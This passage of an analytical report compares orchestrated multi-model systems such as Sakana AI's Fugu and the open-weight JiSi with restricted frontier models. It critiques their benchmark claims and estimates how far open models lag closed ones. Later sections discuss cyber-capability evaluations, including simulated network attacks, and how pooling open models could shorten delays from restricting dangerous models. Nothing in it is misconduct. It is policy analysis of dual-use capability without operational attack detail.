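| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | +1.2 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 58.7 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | −0.2 |
| τ³ Banking | Customer service dialogues | 20.6 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) | 0.0 |
| Long Context Reasoning | Reasoning over long documents | 73.3 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) | −1.0 |
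| MRCRv2 | Finding details in long texts | 93.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) | −1.2 |

Fugu-Ultra led on seven benchmarks, tied on one and trailed on three, with its largest leads in programming. Its lead on Humanity's Last Exam was about five of 2,500 questions, which is practically a tie.

Much of the benefit came from having several specialists available. Averaged over all eleven benchmarks, Fugu-Ultra scored 74.4, while GPT-5.5, the best single worker, scored 70.5. A customer who used the best worker for each benchmark would have averaged 72.8, capturing about 60% of Fugu-Ultra's lead, but would have needed to know in advance which worker suited each kind of task. Fugu-Ultra gained the rest of the lead by choosing workers for each question and combining their efforts.

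#### Where the workers' scores came from

Sakana AI measured Fugu's scores itself but took most of the workers' scores from their developers or from public leaderboards. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, it ran Fugu with Mini-SWE-agent, a simple test harness, for up to 1,000 turns and compared the result with scores the other developers had reported.

Gemini 3.1's published SWE-Bench Pro score was 48.4 in the table from Sakana AI's April beta of Fugu and 54.2 in June. That 5.8-point difference for the same model is larger than Fugu-Ultra's 4.5-point lead over Opus 4.8.

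The LiveCodeBench lead looks even less secure. Fugu-Ultra scored 93.2 in both April and June. In April, the best single model was Opus 4.6 at 92.4, 0.8 points behind. In June, the newer Opus 4.8 scored only 87.8, and Fugu-Ultra's lead over the best worker grew to 4.7 points. The June scores for single models came from the testing company Vals AI. Sakana AI had corrected a fault in its own test software that rejected valid programs because of how they read their input. If Vals AI's software had a similar fault, it would have lowered the single models' scores but not Fugu-Ultra's.

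LiveCodeBench Pro offers a fairer comparison, because Sakana AI ran every model itself and allowed each the same number of retries. Fugu-Ultra scored 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.5. The comparison was still uneven, because Fugu-Ultra can plan up to five steps for a question that a single worker answers once. Sakana AI reports no control that gives one worker the same number of attempts.

#### Sakana AI's own tasks

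Two of Sakana AI's demonstrations used identical settings for every system. In one, each system searched for a program that recovers the reading order of old Japanese letters. On the 25 pages, Fugu-Ultra's program scored 0.776, where 1 is a perfect match with an expert's reading, and the cheaper Fugu's scored 0.473. Of the three single models, labeled A, B and C, Model A scored 0.642, Model B scored 0.449, and Model C never completed the search.

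This is better evidence for orchestration than a comparison with scores taken from other sources, because the search was the same for every system. But the final score came from the same 25 pages used in the search, so the search may have found rules that fit those pages and not others. Sakana AI's product page features a single letter on which Fugu-Ultra scored 0.80 and Model A scored 0.24, a much wider gap than the average across all 25 pages.

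In the other demonstration, each system had one chance to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The programs by Fugu-Ultra, Fugu and one of the single models solved all 300 test cubes. Fugu-Ultra's program averaged 19.72 moves and that single model's averaged 19.76. The programs by the other two single models crashed and solved none. Sakana AI calls code reliability the decisive result, but one program per system is not enough to measure it. A second attempt might have fixed both crashes, and Fugu-Ultra may have had several steps in which to catch such an error.

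### Fugu-Ultra against Fable 5 and Mythos Preview

Sakana AI announced that Fugu-Ultra stood "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, but the company had not run either of those two models. Most of their scores came from Anthropic. Where Anthropic had published none, Sakana AI used scores from leaderboards and outside testing services. The warnings about borrowed scores therefore also apply to this comparison.

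Fugu-Ultra was ahead of both models on Terminal Bench 2.1, LiveCodeBench, GPQA Diamond and CharXiv Reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the lead was 0.9 points. The test has 198 questions, so this is

$$0.009\times198\approx1.8$$

or about two questions. A system that answers 95% of such questions correctly would see its score vary by about 1.5 points in either direction from one set of 198 questions to another. The result supports the view that Fugu-Ultra and the restricted models are close on this test, but it gives no reason to rank one above the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 94.3, was also within about two questions of Fugu-Ultra.

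The models' scores differ more on software repair. Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, according to the blog Build Fast with AI, against 73.7% for Fugu-Ultra and 69.2% for Opus 4.8, Fugu-Ultra's best worker. On these figures, Fugu-Ultra closed about 40% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 but still scored 6.6 points below Fable 5. The exact margins are uncertain because the test set-ups differed.

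The combined system fell clearly short on the benchmark where the single models differ most. This is consistent with the limit on routing, since choosing well among the remaining models doesn't help with problems that none of them can solve.

### What early users found

The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collected user reports from Fugu's first days, which were less enthusiastic than the launch announcement. Ethan Mollick, an AI researcher, called Fugu-Ultra "incredibly slow". His usual programming tests took 30 minutes, and he judged the results fine but worse than Fable's.

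Another user asked for a 3D browser game. He wrote that the first version was notably worse than GPT-5.5's and that the game needed seven or eight rounds of repairs before it ran. That one prompt used up his five-hour allowance on the $20 monthly plan. Developers on Hacker News complained that even the $200 plan bought less than three hours of use a week, and said the quality was not close to Fable's.

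In at least one test, a combined system was faster and cheaper than a single model. Mark Santos had Fugu-Ultra and Opus 4.8 each build a copy of the same arcade game. Fugu-Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but he preferred the game that Opus made.

Fugu's code review, in which it looks for faults in a program someone else has written, drew the most favourable comments. Some developers who criticised Fugu's other work rated its reviews about level with those of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Hamel Husain found it solid at reviews but weaker at building the visible parts of websites. A software engineer quoted by Sakana AI said Fugu raised more than twenty issues where other tools flagged about three.

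A longer list is not necessarily better, because some of the twenty may be false alarms or trivial. Still, review might suit a group because different models can look for different faults in the same program, and a fault that only one of them finds can still go on the list. Building a game requires hundreds of decisions that fit together, so a second opinion on each is less useful.

None of these reports is a controlled test. People who post about a new product are not a random sample, and many had used Fugu for only a few hours. Sakana AI chose which quotations to publish from a trial with nearly 500 users. The benchmark scores leave out speed and price, but the independent reports agree that a system can solve many test problems and still be too slow, or too expensive on a monthly plan, for everyday work.

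### Later versions of Fugu

A combined system's scores rise with those of its member models. Between April and June, Fugu-Ultra's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 54.2 to 73.7, while the best single-model score in Sakana AI's comparison rose from 53.4 to 69.2. Different test conditions may explain part of both increases, but better member models probably account for most of Fugu-Ultra's.

In early 2026, Johan Land's system, which combined several models, held a leading score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. Newer single models then overtook it.

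Sakana AI has since released several more versions, and their pools differ:

| Version | Pool, as far as Sakana AI describes it | Sakana AI's main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu-Ultra v1.1, August | The latest frontier models, without Fable 5 | Up to 7.9 points above v1.0, and ahead of Fable 5 |
| Fugu-Ultra v2.0, September | Open and specialised models, without Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra | Best or joint best on five of eight benchmarks |
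| Fugu Max v1.0, September | Its largest pool, with many open-weight and specialised models | Best on six of ten benchmarks |
| Fugu-Cyber v1.0 | Specialised agents, not named | 86.9% on the security benchmark CyberGym |

Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* attributes the August gains to newer workers. The 7.9-point gain was the largest on any single benchmark, and the biggest improvements were on ProgramBench and Terminal Bench 2.1. The price did not change. The Decoder's *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable* notes that all the numbers came from Sakana AI and that nobody had independently verified them.

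Fable 5 had been back on sale since 1 July, so a general ban no longer explained its absence from the pool. Sakana AI was also comparing a June model with a system built from newer ones. If v1.1 did beat Fable 5, that may be partly because other models had caught up. The result is still useful to customers, but it is weaker evidence that orchestration closed the gap.

Version 2.0's pool makes it more relevant to the question of dependence. Sakana AI says the system performs as well as or better than frontier models. It claims the best or a tied score on five benchmarks: GDP.pdf, Chartography, DeepSWE, Toolathon and SWEFish. Sakana AI built SWEFish from its own programming work, and outsiders can't check it. None of the five was among the eleven benchmarks that Sakana AI used in June, so these results don't show how changing the pool affected performance.

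Outsiders also can't test how Fugu-Ultra and Fugu Max would score without closed models, if any remain in their pools. Sakana AI doesn't disclose which models its systems select for a request. Customers can remove models from the pool of the cheaper Fugu, but the pools of Fugu-Ultra and Fugu Max are fixed.

Fugu Max is meant to be inexpensive. It includes models from Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron family and costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for Fugu-Ultra v2.0. Sakana AI compared Fugu Max with models in a similar price range, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, which is why it and Fugu-Ultra can both be credited with a best score on GDP.pdf. Fugu Max's lead over these cheaper models does not show that it matches Fable 5.

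Fugu-Cyber comes closest to the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. Sakana AI limited Fugu-Cyber's release because of the sensitive work it can do. On CyberGym, which tests whether a system can find and prove software vulnerabilities, gmagazine lists scores of 86.9% for Fugu-Cyber, 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Fugu-Cyber leads by 1.3 points, but each company reported its own score. GPT-5.5, a general model, had already reached 81.8%.

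On CTI-REALM, which tests whether a system can turn reports about attackers into working detection methods, Fugu-Cyber scored 72.1%. In Microsoft's own evaluation, the three best systems, all based on Claude models, had scored between 62.4% and 68.5%. Sakana AI calls its figure a success rate, but the benchmark gives partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, so Fugu-Cyber didn't necessarily complete 72.1% of the tasks.

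## How far can a group made only of open-weight models get?

OpenRouter's budget panel came closest to matching Fable 5 with cheap and mostly open-weight models. Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro researched the 100 DRACO tasks, and the final answers scored 64.7. Fable 5 scored 65.3 on the 93 tasks it completed. Thomas put the panel's cost at half of Fable's.

The panel was not an open pool, though, because Gemini 3 Flash is closed and so is Opus 4.8, which wrote every final answer.

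### How much of the budget panel's score came from Opus

The panel of three cheap models scored 4.4 points higher than its best member, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 60.3 alone. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points over a single report when it wrote a final answer from two of its own reports, so a strong synthesiser can add more than the panel gained, even without other models. The panel's gain may come from useful differences between the three models, or mostly from Opus's ability to improve a draft.

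Two further runs would help to separate these explanations, but Thomas published neither. In the first, Opus would rewrite DeepSeek's report without seeing the others, and in the second, DeepSeek would write the final answer from the same three reports.

In his May edition, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the final answers and the same panel scored 63.8. Flash scored only 42.0 alone, which suggests that a panel doesn't need a strong synthesiser. DeepSeek and Kimi both outscored Flash in June, so one of them might also work as the synthesiser. But a model's solo score is a poor guide to how well it synthesises. In TrustedRouter's test, GPT-5.5 outscored Opus when each worked alone, but it wrote much worse final answers from the same reports.

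The May edition also seems to have understated how well DeepSeek and Kimi perform, since both scored far higher in June and in TrustedRouter's test. The May panel beat its best member by 21.8 points in the May results, but its score was only 3.5 points above DeepSeek's June score.

TrustedRouter repeated the budget panel with Opus as the synthesiser and got 62.6, which is 2.7 points above DeepSeek's score in the same set-up and slightly below GPT-5.5's 63.0. The two companies' results for the panel differ by 2.1 points, more than three times the 0.6-point gap between the panel and Fable 5 in OpenRouter's test. The panel probably beats DeepSeek alone, but these tests can't show whether it equals Fable.

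### JiSi, a system with ten open-weight models

*Beyond Gemini-3-Pro* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter test. Its system, JiSi, requires no closed model. It uses ten open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and the Shanghai AI Lab. One of the ten writes the final answer, and the small model that helps to choose among them is also open-weight.

JiSi depends on a bank of old questions for which it already knows which models answered correctly. When a new question arrives, it does the following:

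1. It finds old questions with similar wording and gives each model a score based on its record on them.
2. The model with the highest score becomes the synthesiser, and the highest-scoring few answer the question.
3. JiSi compares their answers, and the length of their reasoning, with those in the bank. It keeps the old questions that resemble the new one in these respects as well, and scores the models again.
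4. It discards answers from models whose new scores are too far below the best. If one answer is left, the customer gets it unchanged. Otherwise the synthesiser combines those that remain.

The first score is

$$g_j=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}}s_i\,v_{ij}$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of similar old questions, $s_i$ is the similarity of question $i$ to the new one, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if model $j$ got that question right and 0 if it didn't. Suppose three old questions have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. A model that solved the first two scores 1.7, and a model that solved the first and third scores 1.4.

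The third step is there because questions with almost the same wording can require models to do very different amounts of reasoning. For example, it is trivial to prove that every large even number is the sum of two odd numbers, but nobody has proved that every large even number is the sum of two primes. Discarding answers in step 4 helped most on hard questions, where 22% of all the models' answers were right, compared with 31% of the answers JiSi kept.

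#### JiSi against Gemini 3 Pro

Tang and colleagues compared JiSi with seven closed models on nine benchmarks. The strongest was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, about two months before the paper. The table also gives the best score among the ten open models on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Best open model | JiSi | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Competition mathematics | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
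| LiveMathBench | Mathematics | 78.4 | 81.1 | 78.4 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 88.3 | 86.7 | 91.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 27.2 | 27.6 | 33.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard multiple choice | 87.4 | 86.8 | 89.3 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 54.0 | 53.7 | 70.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 86.8 | 89.3 | 89.6 |
| SWE-bench | Software repair in one reply | 40.7 | 41.3 | 18.0 |
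| Arena-Hard | Difficult chat requests | 77.8 | 88.4 | 74.6 |

JiSi's pool of open models averaged 72.15, ahead of the best closed model in the comparison, Gemini 3 Pro, at 71.00. The best single open model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, averaged 65.59.

The lead depends on the software benchmark. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro is ahead by 77.6 to 76.0. In this version of the benchmark, each model got all the material at once and had to answer in a single reply, without opening files or running tests. Gemini 3 Pro solved 18% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 12.7%, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale solved 40.7% without any orchestration.

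JiSi won on only three of the nine benchmarks. Its lead on LiveMathBench appears to be a single question, since the scores are consistent with a 37-question test. Its largest loss was on SimpleQA, which tests isolated facts that a group can't supply if none of its models learned them.

#### How much came from combining

JiSi gained 6.56 points over DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It scored 69.68 when it skipped the synthesis step and used only the answer from the model it ranked highest. Choosing the model therefore accounted for 4.09 points of the gain, and combining answers for the other 2.47.

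Tang and colleagues also ran simpler methods on the same open models. A vote of all ten scored 61.69, well below the best individual model. Mixture-of-agents with the three best models for each benchmark reached 67.58. The best of these methods was a vote among four answers from the best model for each benchmark. It scored 70.66, only 1.49 points below JiSi, and cost about as much to run.

Tang and colleagues object that this rival had to be told which benchmark each question came from, and customers' questions don't come with such labels. The objection is fair, but JiSi had a similar advantage. Its bank held 70% of the questions from the same nine benchmarks and the test used the other 30%, so every test question had similar ones in the bank. A company that wanted JiSi to handle insurance claims would first have to collect claims with known answers and run all the models on them.

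JiSi's results improved in every field tested as the group grew from five models to ten, added in order of release. Several of the later models were stronger than the earlier ones, and the last was the strongest, so the improvement may come more from the quality of the new models than from their number.

JiSi is good evidence that a group of open-weight models can come close to a recent frontier model on short, checkable questions, but the evidence that such a group can surpass one is much weaker.

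### How far single open models are behind

The gap between individual open and closed models determines how much orchestration must add for a group of open models to match a closed one. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, meaning the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it.

To measure how far open models lag, the research institute Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *How far behind are open models* collects about 110 lags from 17 benchmarks and separates benchmarks with public questions from those with mostly private ones. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, averages 18 benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps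 a common scale over time.

| Source | Period | Lag of the leading open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | To October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, public questions | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private questions | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Dborin | To June 2026 | Just under 5 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

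How far behind open models appear depends most on whether the test questions are public or private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and this seems to raise open models' scores more than closed models'. Private tests can be biased against open models because evaluators, to keep the questions secret, often run these models through outside hosts, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores. *How far behind are open models* speculates that the lag is probably even longer on real work than on private tests. On cyber tasks, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag between those for public and private questions.

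#### Is the gap widening?

In April 2026, the best open models scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By late November, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 was at 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article adds that the index's methods had recently changed and that the new tests hurt Chinese models. Part of the apparent increase in the gap, from 6 points to 18, therefore comes from the change in methods.

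On Raschka's common scale, the gap between open-weight models and the frontier has not steadily widened. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it was released in December.

A lag also grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so delays matter. Kimi's went from 64 days to 93 between 4 November and 3 December without any change to the model. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November release and may slip into 2027, according to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. A person familiar with Moonshot AI said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power.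 Tom's Hardware mentions a possible lag of nine months. These forecasts are based on new American chip rules and on closed developers' efforts to stop distillation, and no benchmark has yet confirmed them.

Extrapolation has already failed once in the other direction. In June, Dborin fitted a line to the lag on the Intelligence Index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't believe it, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had barely moved. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index.

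### How many months orchestration would have to supply

Orchestration would have to make up this lag for an open pool to match the closed frontier. By the estimates above, that means three to six months of progress on general or public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

JiSi allows a rough estimate of what orchestration can deliver, because Tang and colleagues scored several generations of closed models on the same test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, averaged 62.61. Gemini 3 Pro came out five months later and averaged 71.00. At that pace, JiSi's gain of 6.56 points over its best member is worth

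$$\frac{6.56}{(71.00-62.61)/5}\approx3.9\text{ months}$$

The estimate is very different using OpenAI's models. GPT-5 averaged 64.30, and GPT-5.2, released four months later, averaged 66.20. At that pace, the same gain represents about 14 months of progress. The Google pair is the better guide because it ends with the highest-scoring closed model, but the estimate varies more than threefold depending on the company, so it is too rough to treat as a measurement.

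Epoch AI's index has the same problem. It puts the gap in early 2026 at four months, or eight points, and compares those eight points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the same eight points can correspond to either four months or more than eight.

The scores are uncertain as well. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0), which was eight months older, and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which came out three days after Kimi. Some of the uncertainty probably affects all the models alike, so Kimi's position relative to the others may be more certain than its score.

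If orchestration adds the equivalent of about four months of model progress, it could close most or all of the gap with frontier models on public benchmarks and roughly half of it on private ones. That fits JiSi's near tie with Gemini 3 Pro, since most of the benchmarks JiSi was tested on have public questions. But four months is probably an overestimate for unfamiliar work, where JiSi would have no bank of similar questions to consult.

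### Frontier models can join groups too

An open pool that catches up with a single frontier model may still be behind, because the owners of frontier models can use orchestration too. If orchestration raises both sides equally, the original gap remains. On DRACO, the budget panel came within 0.6 points of Fable 5 alone, but it was 4.3 points behind the combination of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 as the synthesiser, which scored 69.0.

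The same test suggests that pairing may help a stronger model less than a weaker one. Fable 5 scored 6.5 points more than Opus 4.8 when each worked alone, but the gap shrank to 1.4 points when each was paired with GPT-5.5. A second report may make up for many of the weaker model's omissions, leaving the stronger model less to add. Or Opus, which wrote the final answers for both pairs, may not have made full use of Fable's reports. Thomas published no run in which Fable wrote the final answer, so the advantage of a group with Fable could be larger.

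Frontier models keep improving, and a group of open-weight models that is always a few months behind them can't be the best available. That is a strong argument against relying on such a group for companies competing to sell the best model and for governments that want their country's AI to stay ahead.

It is a weaker argument where the concern is a particular harmful ability. A system that can do some dangerous task doesn't become less dangerous because a better one exists. Suppose a closed model first reaches the level needed for the task at time $t_0$, single open models follow after a lag $L$, and orchestration is worth $G$ months of progress. An open pool then reaches that level at about

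$$t_0+L-G$$

If open models lag the closed model by eight months and combining them makes up four, restricting access to the closed model delays open models from matching its capability by four months instead of eight. A wider gap means a longer delay, but the combined open models will still eventually reach that level unless open models stop improving.

On Raschka's general index, a single open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has passed Fable 5, the model that Washington restricted in June, without orchestration. Kimi scored 337, and the first closed model to reach that score was Fable 5.1, released in September, so Fable 5 must have scored lower. Kimi's weights became public on 4 November, just under five months after Fable 5's launch. By then closed models had improved, and Fable 5.2 stood at 368 in early December. A general index can't show that Kimi equals Fable 5 in every field, let alone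 Mythos 5 in cybersecurity.

Ordinary work has thresholds of this kind too. A programmer commenting on *How far behind are open models* had access to Opus 4.6 but sometimes chose a much smaller open model, because its limits forced him to keep checking and understanding the code. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. A customer with such tasks may not need a better closed model.

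### Hardware and running costs

Running an open pool without any provider's permission takes a lot of computer memory. A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, so the minimum number of chips is

$$\left\lceil\frac{N\,b}{8M}\right\rceil$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $b$ is the number of bits used to store each one, and $M$ is one chip's memory in bytes. The brackets mean rounding up. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 models have about 1 trillion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and Huawei's Ascend 950DT has 144, by Tom's Hardware's figures.

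| Size of the model | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Rubin chips | Ascend 950DT chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights | 4 | 500 GB | 2 | 4 |
| 1 trillion weights | 8 | 1,000 GB | 4 | 7 |
| 2.4 trillion weights | 4 | 1,200 GB | 5 | 9 |
| 2.4 trillion weights | 8 | 2,400 GB | 9 | 17 |

These are minimums because the chips also need memory for the text the models are working on, and this memory grows with the length of the task and the number of users. Storing each weight in 4 bits saves space but can reduce quality.

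A panel of three models with a trillion weights each would need at least six Rubin chips, or twelve of Huawei's, to keep all three in memory at 4 bits per weight. A company or a university could manage that, but few individuals could. Loading the models one at a time would take less memory but add a long wait at every switch.

Fusing one model with itself avoids the problem, because a single copy of the weights can write all the reports and the final answer. The developer protoLabsAI chose this design for local use because several models wouldn't fit on one shared graphics card. Opus's gain from self-fusion is encouraging, but an open model may be worse than Opus at combining the reports. Running DeepSeek fused with itself on DRACO would be a cheap way to test this.

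Models small enough to run on a home computer are much weaker. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B scores 20 on the Intelligence Index, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Fable 5.2. Small models do improve, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models that fit on consumer graphics cards trail the frontier by a year or less. Even so, a pool of such models would start much further behind than the pools of large models in these tests.

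Renting is cheaper at first. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task at $0.32 for GLM-5.2, $0.94 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Fable 5. If writing the final answer costs as much as writing a report, three GLM-5.2 reports and a GLM-5.2 synthesis would cost $1.28, less than half the price of Fable 5. The same setup with Kimi K3 would cost $3.76, more than Fable 5 itself. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 and scored within one point of Fable 5, so it was a simpler choice for a customer who only wanted to save money.

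JiSi's tests cost $63 in total, compared with $135 for Gemini 3 Pro. Hosts of open models charged much lower prices, and JiSi skipped the synthesis when one answer was clearly ahead.

These are hosts' prices, and hosts spread the cost of their chips over many customers. An owner pays for the chips whether or not they are busy. If a set of machines costs $60 an hour to own and run, a pool that handles 200 tasks in that hour costs $0.30 per task, and a pool that handles ten tasks costs $6 each. Self-hosting therefore suits organisations with enough steady work to keep the machines busy, or those that would pay extra for a system nobody else can switch off.

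## Do the gains carry over to long tasks and dangerous capabilities?

Most of the combined systems' scores from 2026 come from tasks that end with one answer, report or repair. The work that worries governments is often longer. An attack on a company's network takes dozens of steps, many of which depend on earlier ones, and a week's worth of programming is similar. A difference between two systems that hardly shows on a short test can decide whether this longer work succeeds, and it may favour either the group or the single model.

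### Errors over a hundred steps

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, all of them have to succeed, and each succeeds with probability $p$ whatever happened before. The chance of finishing is

$$p^n$$

With $p=0.99$ and $n=100$, the chance of finishing the task is 37%. With $p=0.98$, it is 13%, so the better system finishes almost three times as often. On a test of single steps, the two systems would score 99% and 98%, and an evaluator with a few hundred questions couldn't tell them apart.

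This could work in a group's favour. If a second model checks every step and halves the error rate, $p$ rises to 0.995 and the chance of finishing rises to 61%. The number of steps the model has an even chance of completing doubles, from 69 to 138. A short benchmark would show a gain of only half a percentage point, which badly understates how much the checker helps on long tasks.

The checker must also avoid changing correct work, because if it introduces errors into one in 200 correct steps, the error rate returns to about 1%. And since models tend to make the same mistakes, a second model may catch fewer than half of the first one's errors.

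Passing work between models causes losses of its own, because the next model may not learn something that the last one knew. Suppose the work changes hands nine times in the hundred steps, and each handover has some chance of losing a fact that the task can't do without:

| System | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One model, 99% reliable per step | 37% |
| Checker halves the error rate, no handovers | 61% |
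| Same, with nine handovers that each fail 2% of the time | 51% |
| Same, with nine handovers that each fail 5.4% of the time | 37% |
| Same, with nine handovers that each fail 10% of the time | 23% |

Fugu-Ultra's isolation of its workers keeps their approaches independent but makes each handover riskier.

Many real tasks can tolerate more errors than this formula implies, because a model can notice a mistake and go back. Some are more like a search than a chain of steps. In a search, a wrong turn wastes time but doesn't ruin the result, and a model that looks in different places is useful even if it is less reliable. The security-testing company XBOW compares its own work to prospecting, in which an agent follows false leads for a while and then needs a couple of great ideas. For such tasks, it recommends "model alloys", agents that alternate between different models.

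### Fourteen hours of automated research

Thomas's test of Fusion had no long tasks, but Sakana AI ran Fugu-Ultra on one using AutoResearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In AutoResearch, an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. It edits the training code, runs it, and keeps the change only if the small model gets better at predicting text it wasn't trained on. The score, in bits per byte, is the average amount of information missing from the small model's prediction of each byte of that text, so lower is better.

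Sakana AI gave Fugu-Ultra and three single models 123 experiments each, which took about 14 hours, and repeated the whole run three times. The single models were Fugu-Ultra's own workers, again labeled A, B and C.

| System | Average of three runs | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu-Ultra | 0.9774 | 0.0019 | 0.9748 |
| Model C | 0.9781 | 0.0011 | 0.9766 |
| Model B | 0.9793 | 0.0025 | 0.9758 |
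| Model A | 0.9822 | 0.0017 | 0.9799 |

Fugu-Ultra came first, but its lead over Model C was 0.0007, well below the variation between its own runs. The standard error of that lead is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0019^2+0.0011^2}{3}}\approx0.0013$$

so the lead is only about half a standard error. If the true difference were 0.0007, an evaluator would need nearly 80 runs of each system for an 80% chance of detecting it. The lead over Model B is about one standard error, and only the lead over Model A, at more than three, is hard to put down to chance. Sakana AI also credits Fugu-Ultra with greater consistency. That is true in comparison with Model B, but Models A and C both varied less than Fugu-Ultra did.

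The test is long, but one mistake doesn't derail the steps that follow. AutoResearch discards every change that doesn't help, so a bad idea wastes only one of 123 experiments. Groups of models should do best in this kind of search, where a good verifier checks each result, but the best single model still nearly tied the group. The test included neither Fable 5 nor Mythos.

Sakana AI's product page has two more tests that involve many successive decisions. In one, Fugu played chess without seeing the board and checkmated three leading models and a chess program that plays at a strong amateur level. A single blunder can lose the game, so this test is closer to a long chain of steps in which one error can ruin the result, but the page shows only one game against each opponent.

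In the other, each system traded one stock over 50 weeks. Sakana AI reports that Fugu-Ultra gained 19.4% on average over five runs, while the other models gained less than 15%. The standard deviation across Fugu-Ultra's runs was about 6 percentage points. All five runs used the same stock and the same 50 weeks, and Sakana AI says the result doesn't establish that Fugu-Ultra would trade well elsewhere.

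### Simulated attacks on a network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cybersecurity abilities on both short and long tasks. Its narrow tasks each test one security skill, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level ones. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. AISI built the best-known range, "The Last Ones", because even expert-level narrow tasks test skills in isolation. It imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

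Only a few models have completed the range:

| Model | Availability | Complete attacks on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed, restricted | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, on general sale | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 1 of 10 |

AISI reported the first two results. It also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. TechInformed reported Kimi K3's single success in *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

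Ten attempts give only rough rates, with 95% intervals of 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and below 1% to 45% for Kimi K3. All these models started with access to the network, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cautions that the cyber ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The missing penalty matters for any system that relies on repeated attempts. If Kimi K3's true success rate were 10%, nine independent attempts would have a 61% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by Mythos Preview. But on a defended network, the first failed attempt might alert someone.

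In July 2026, before Kimi K3's weights were public, AISI compared two other open-weight models with older closed ones:

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on 70 narrow tasks | Closest closed model on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

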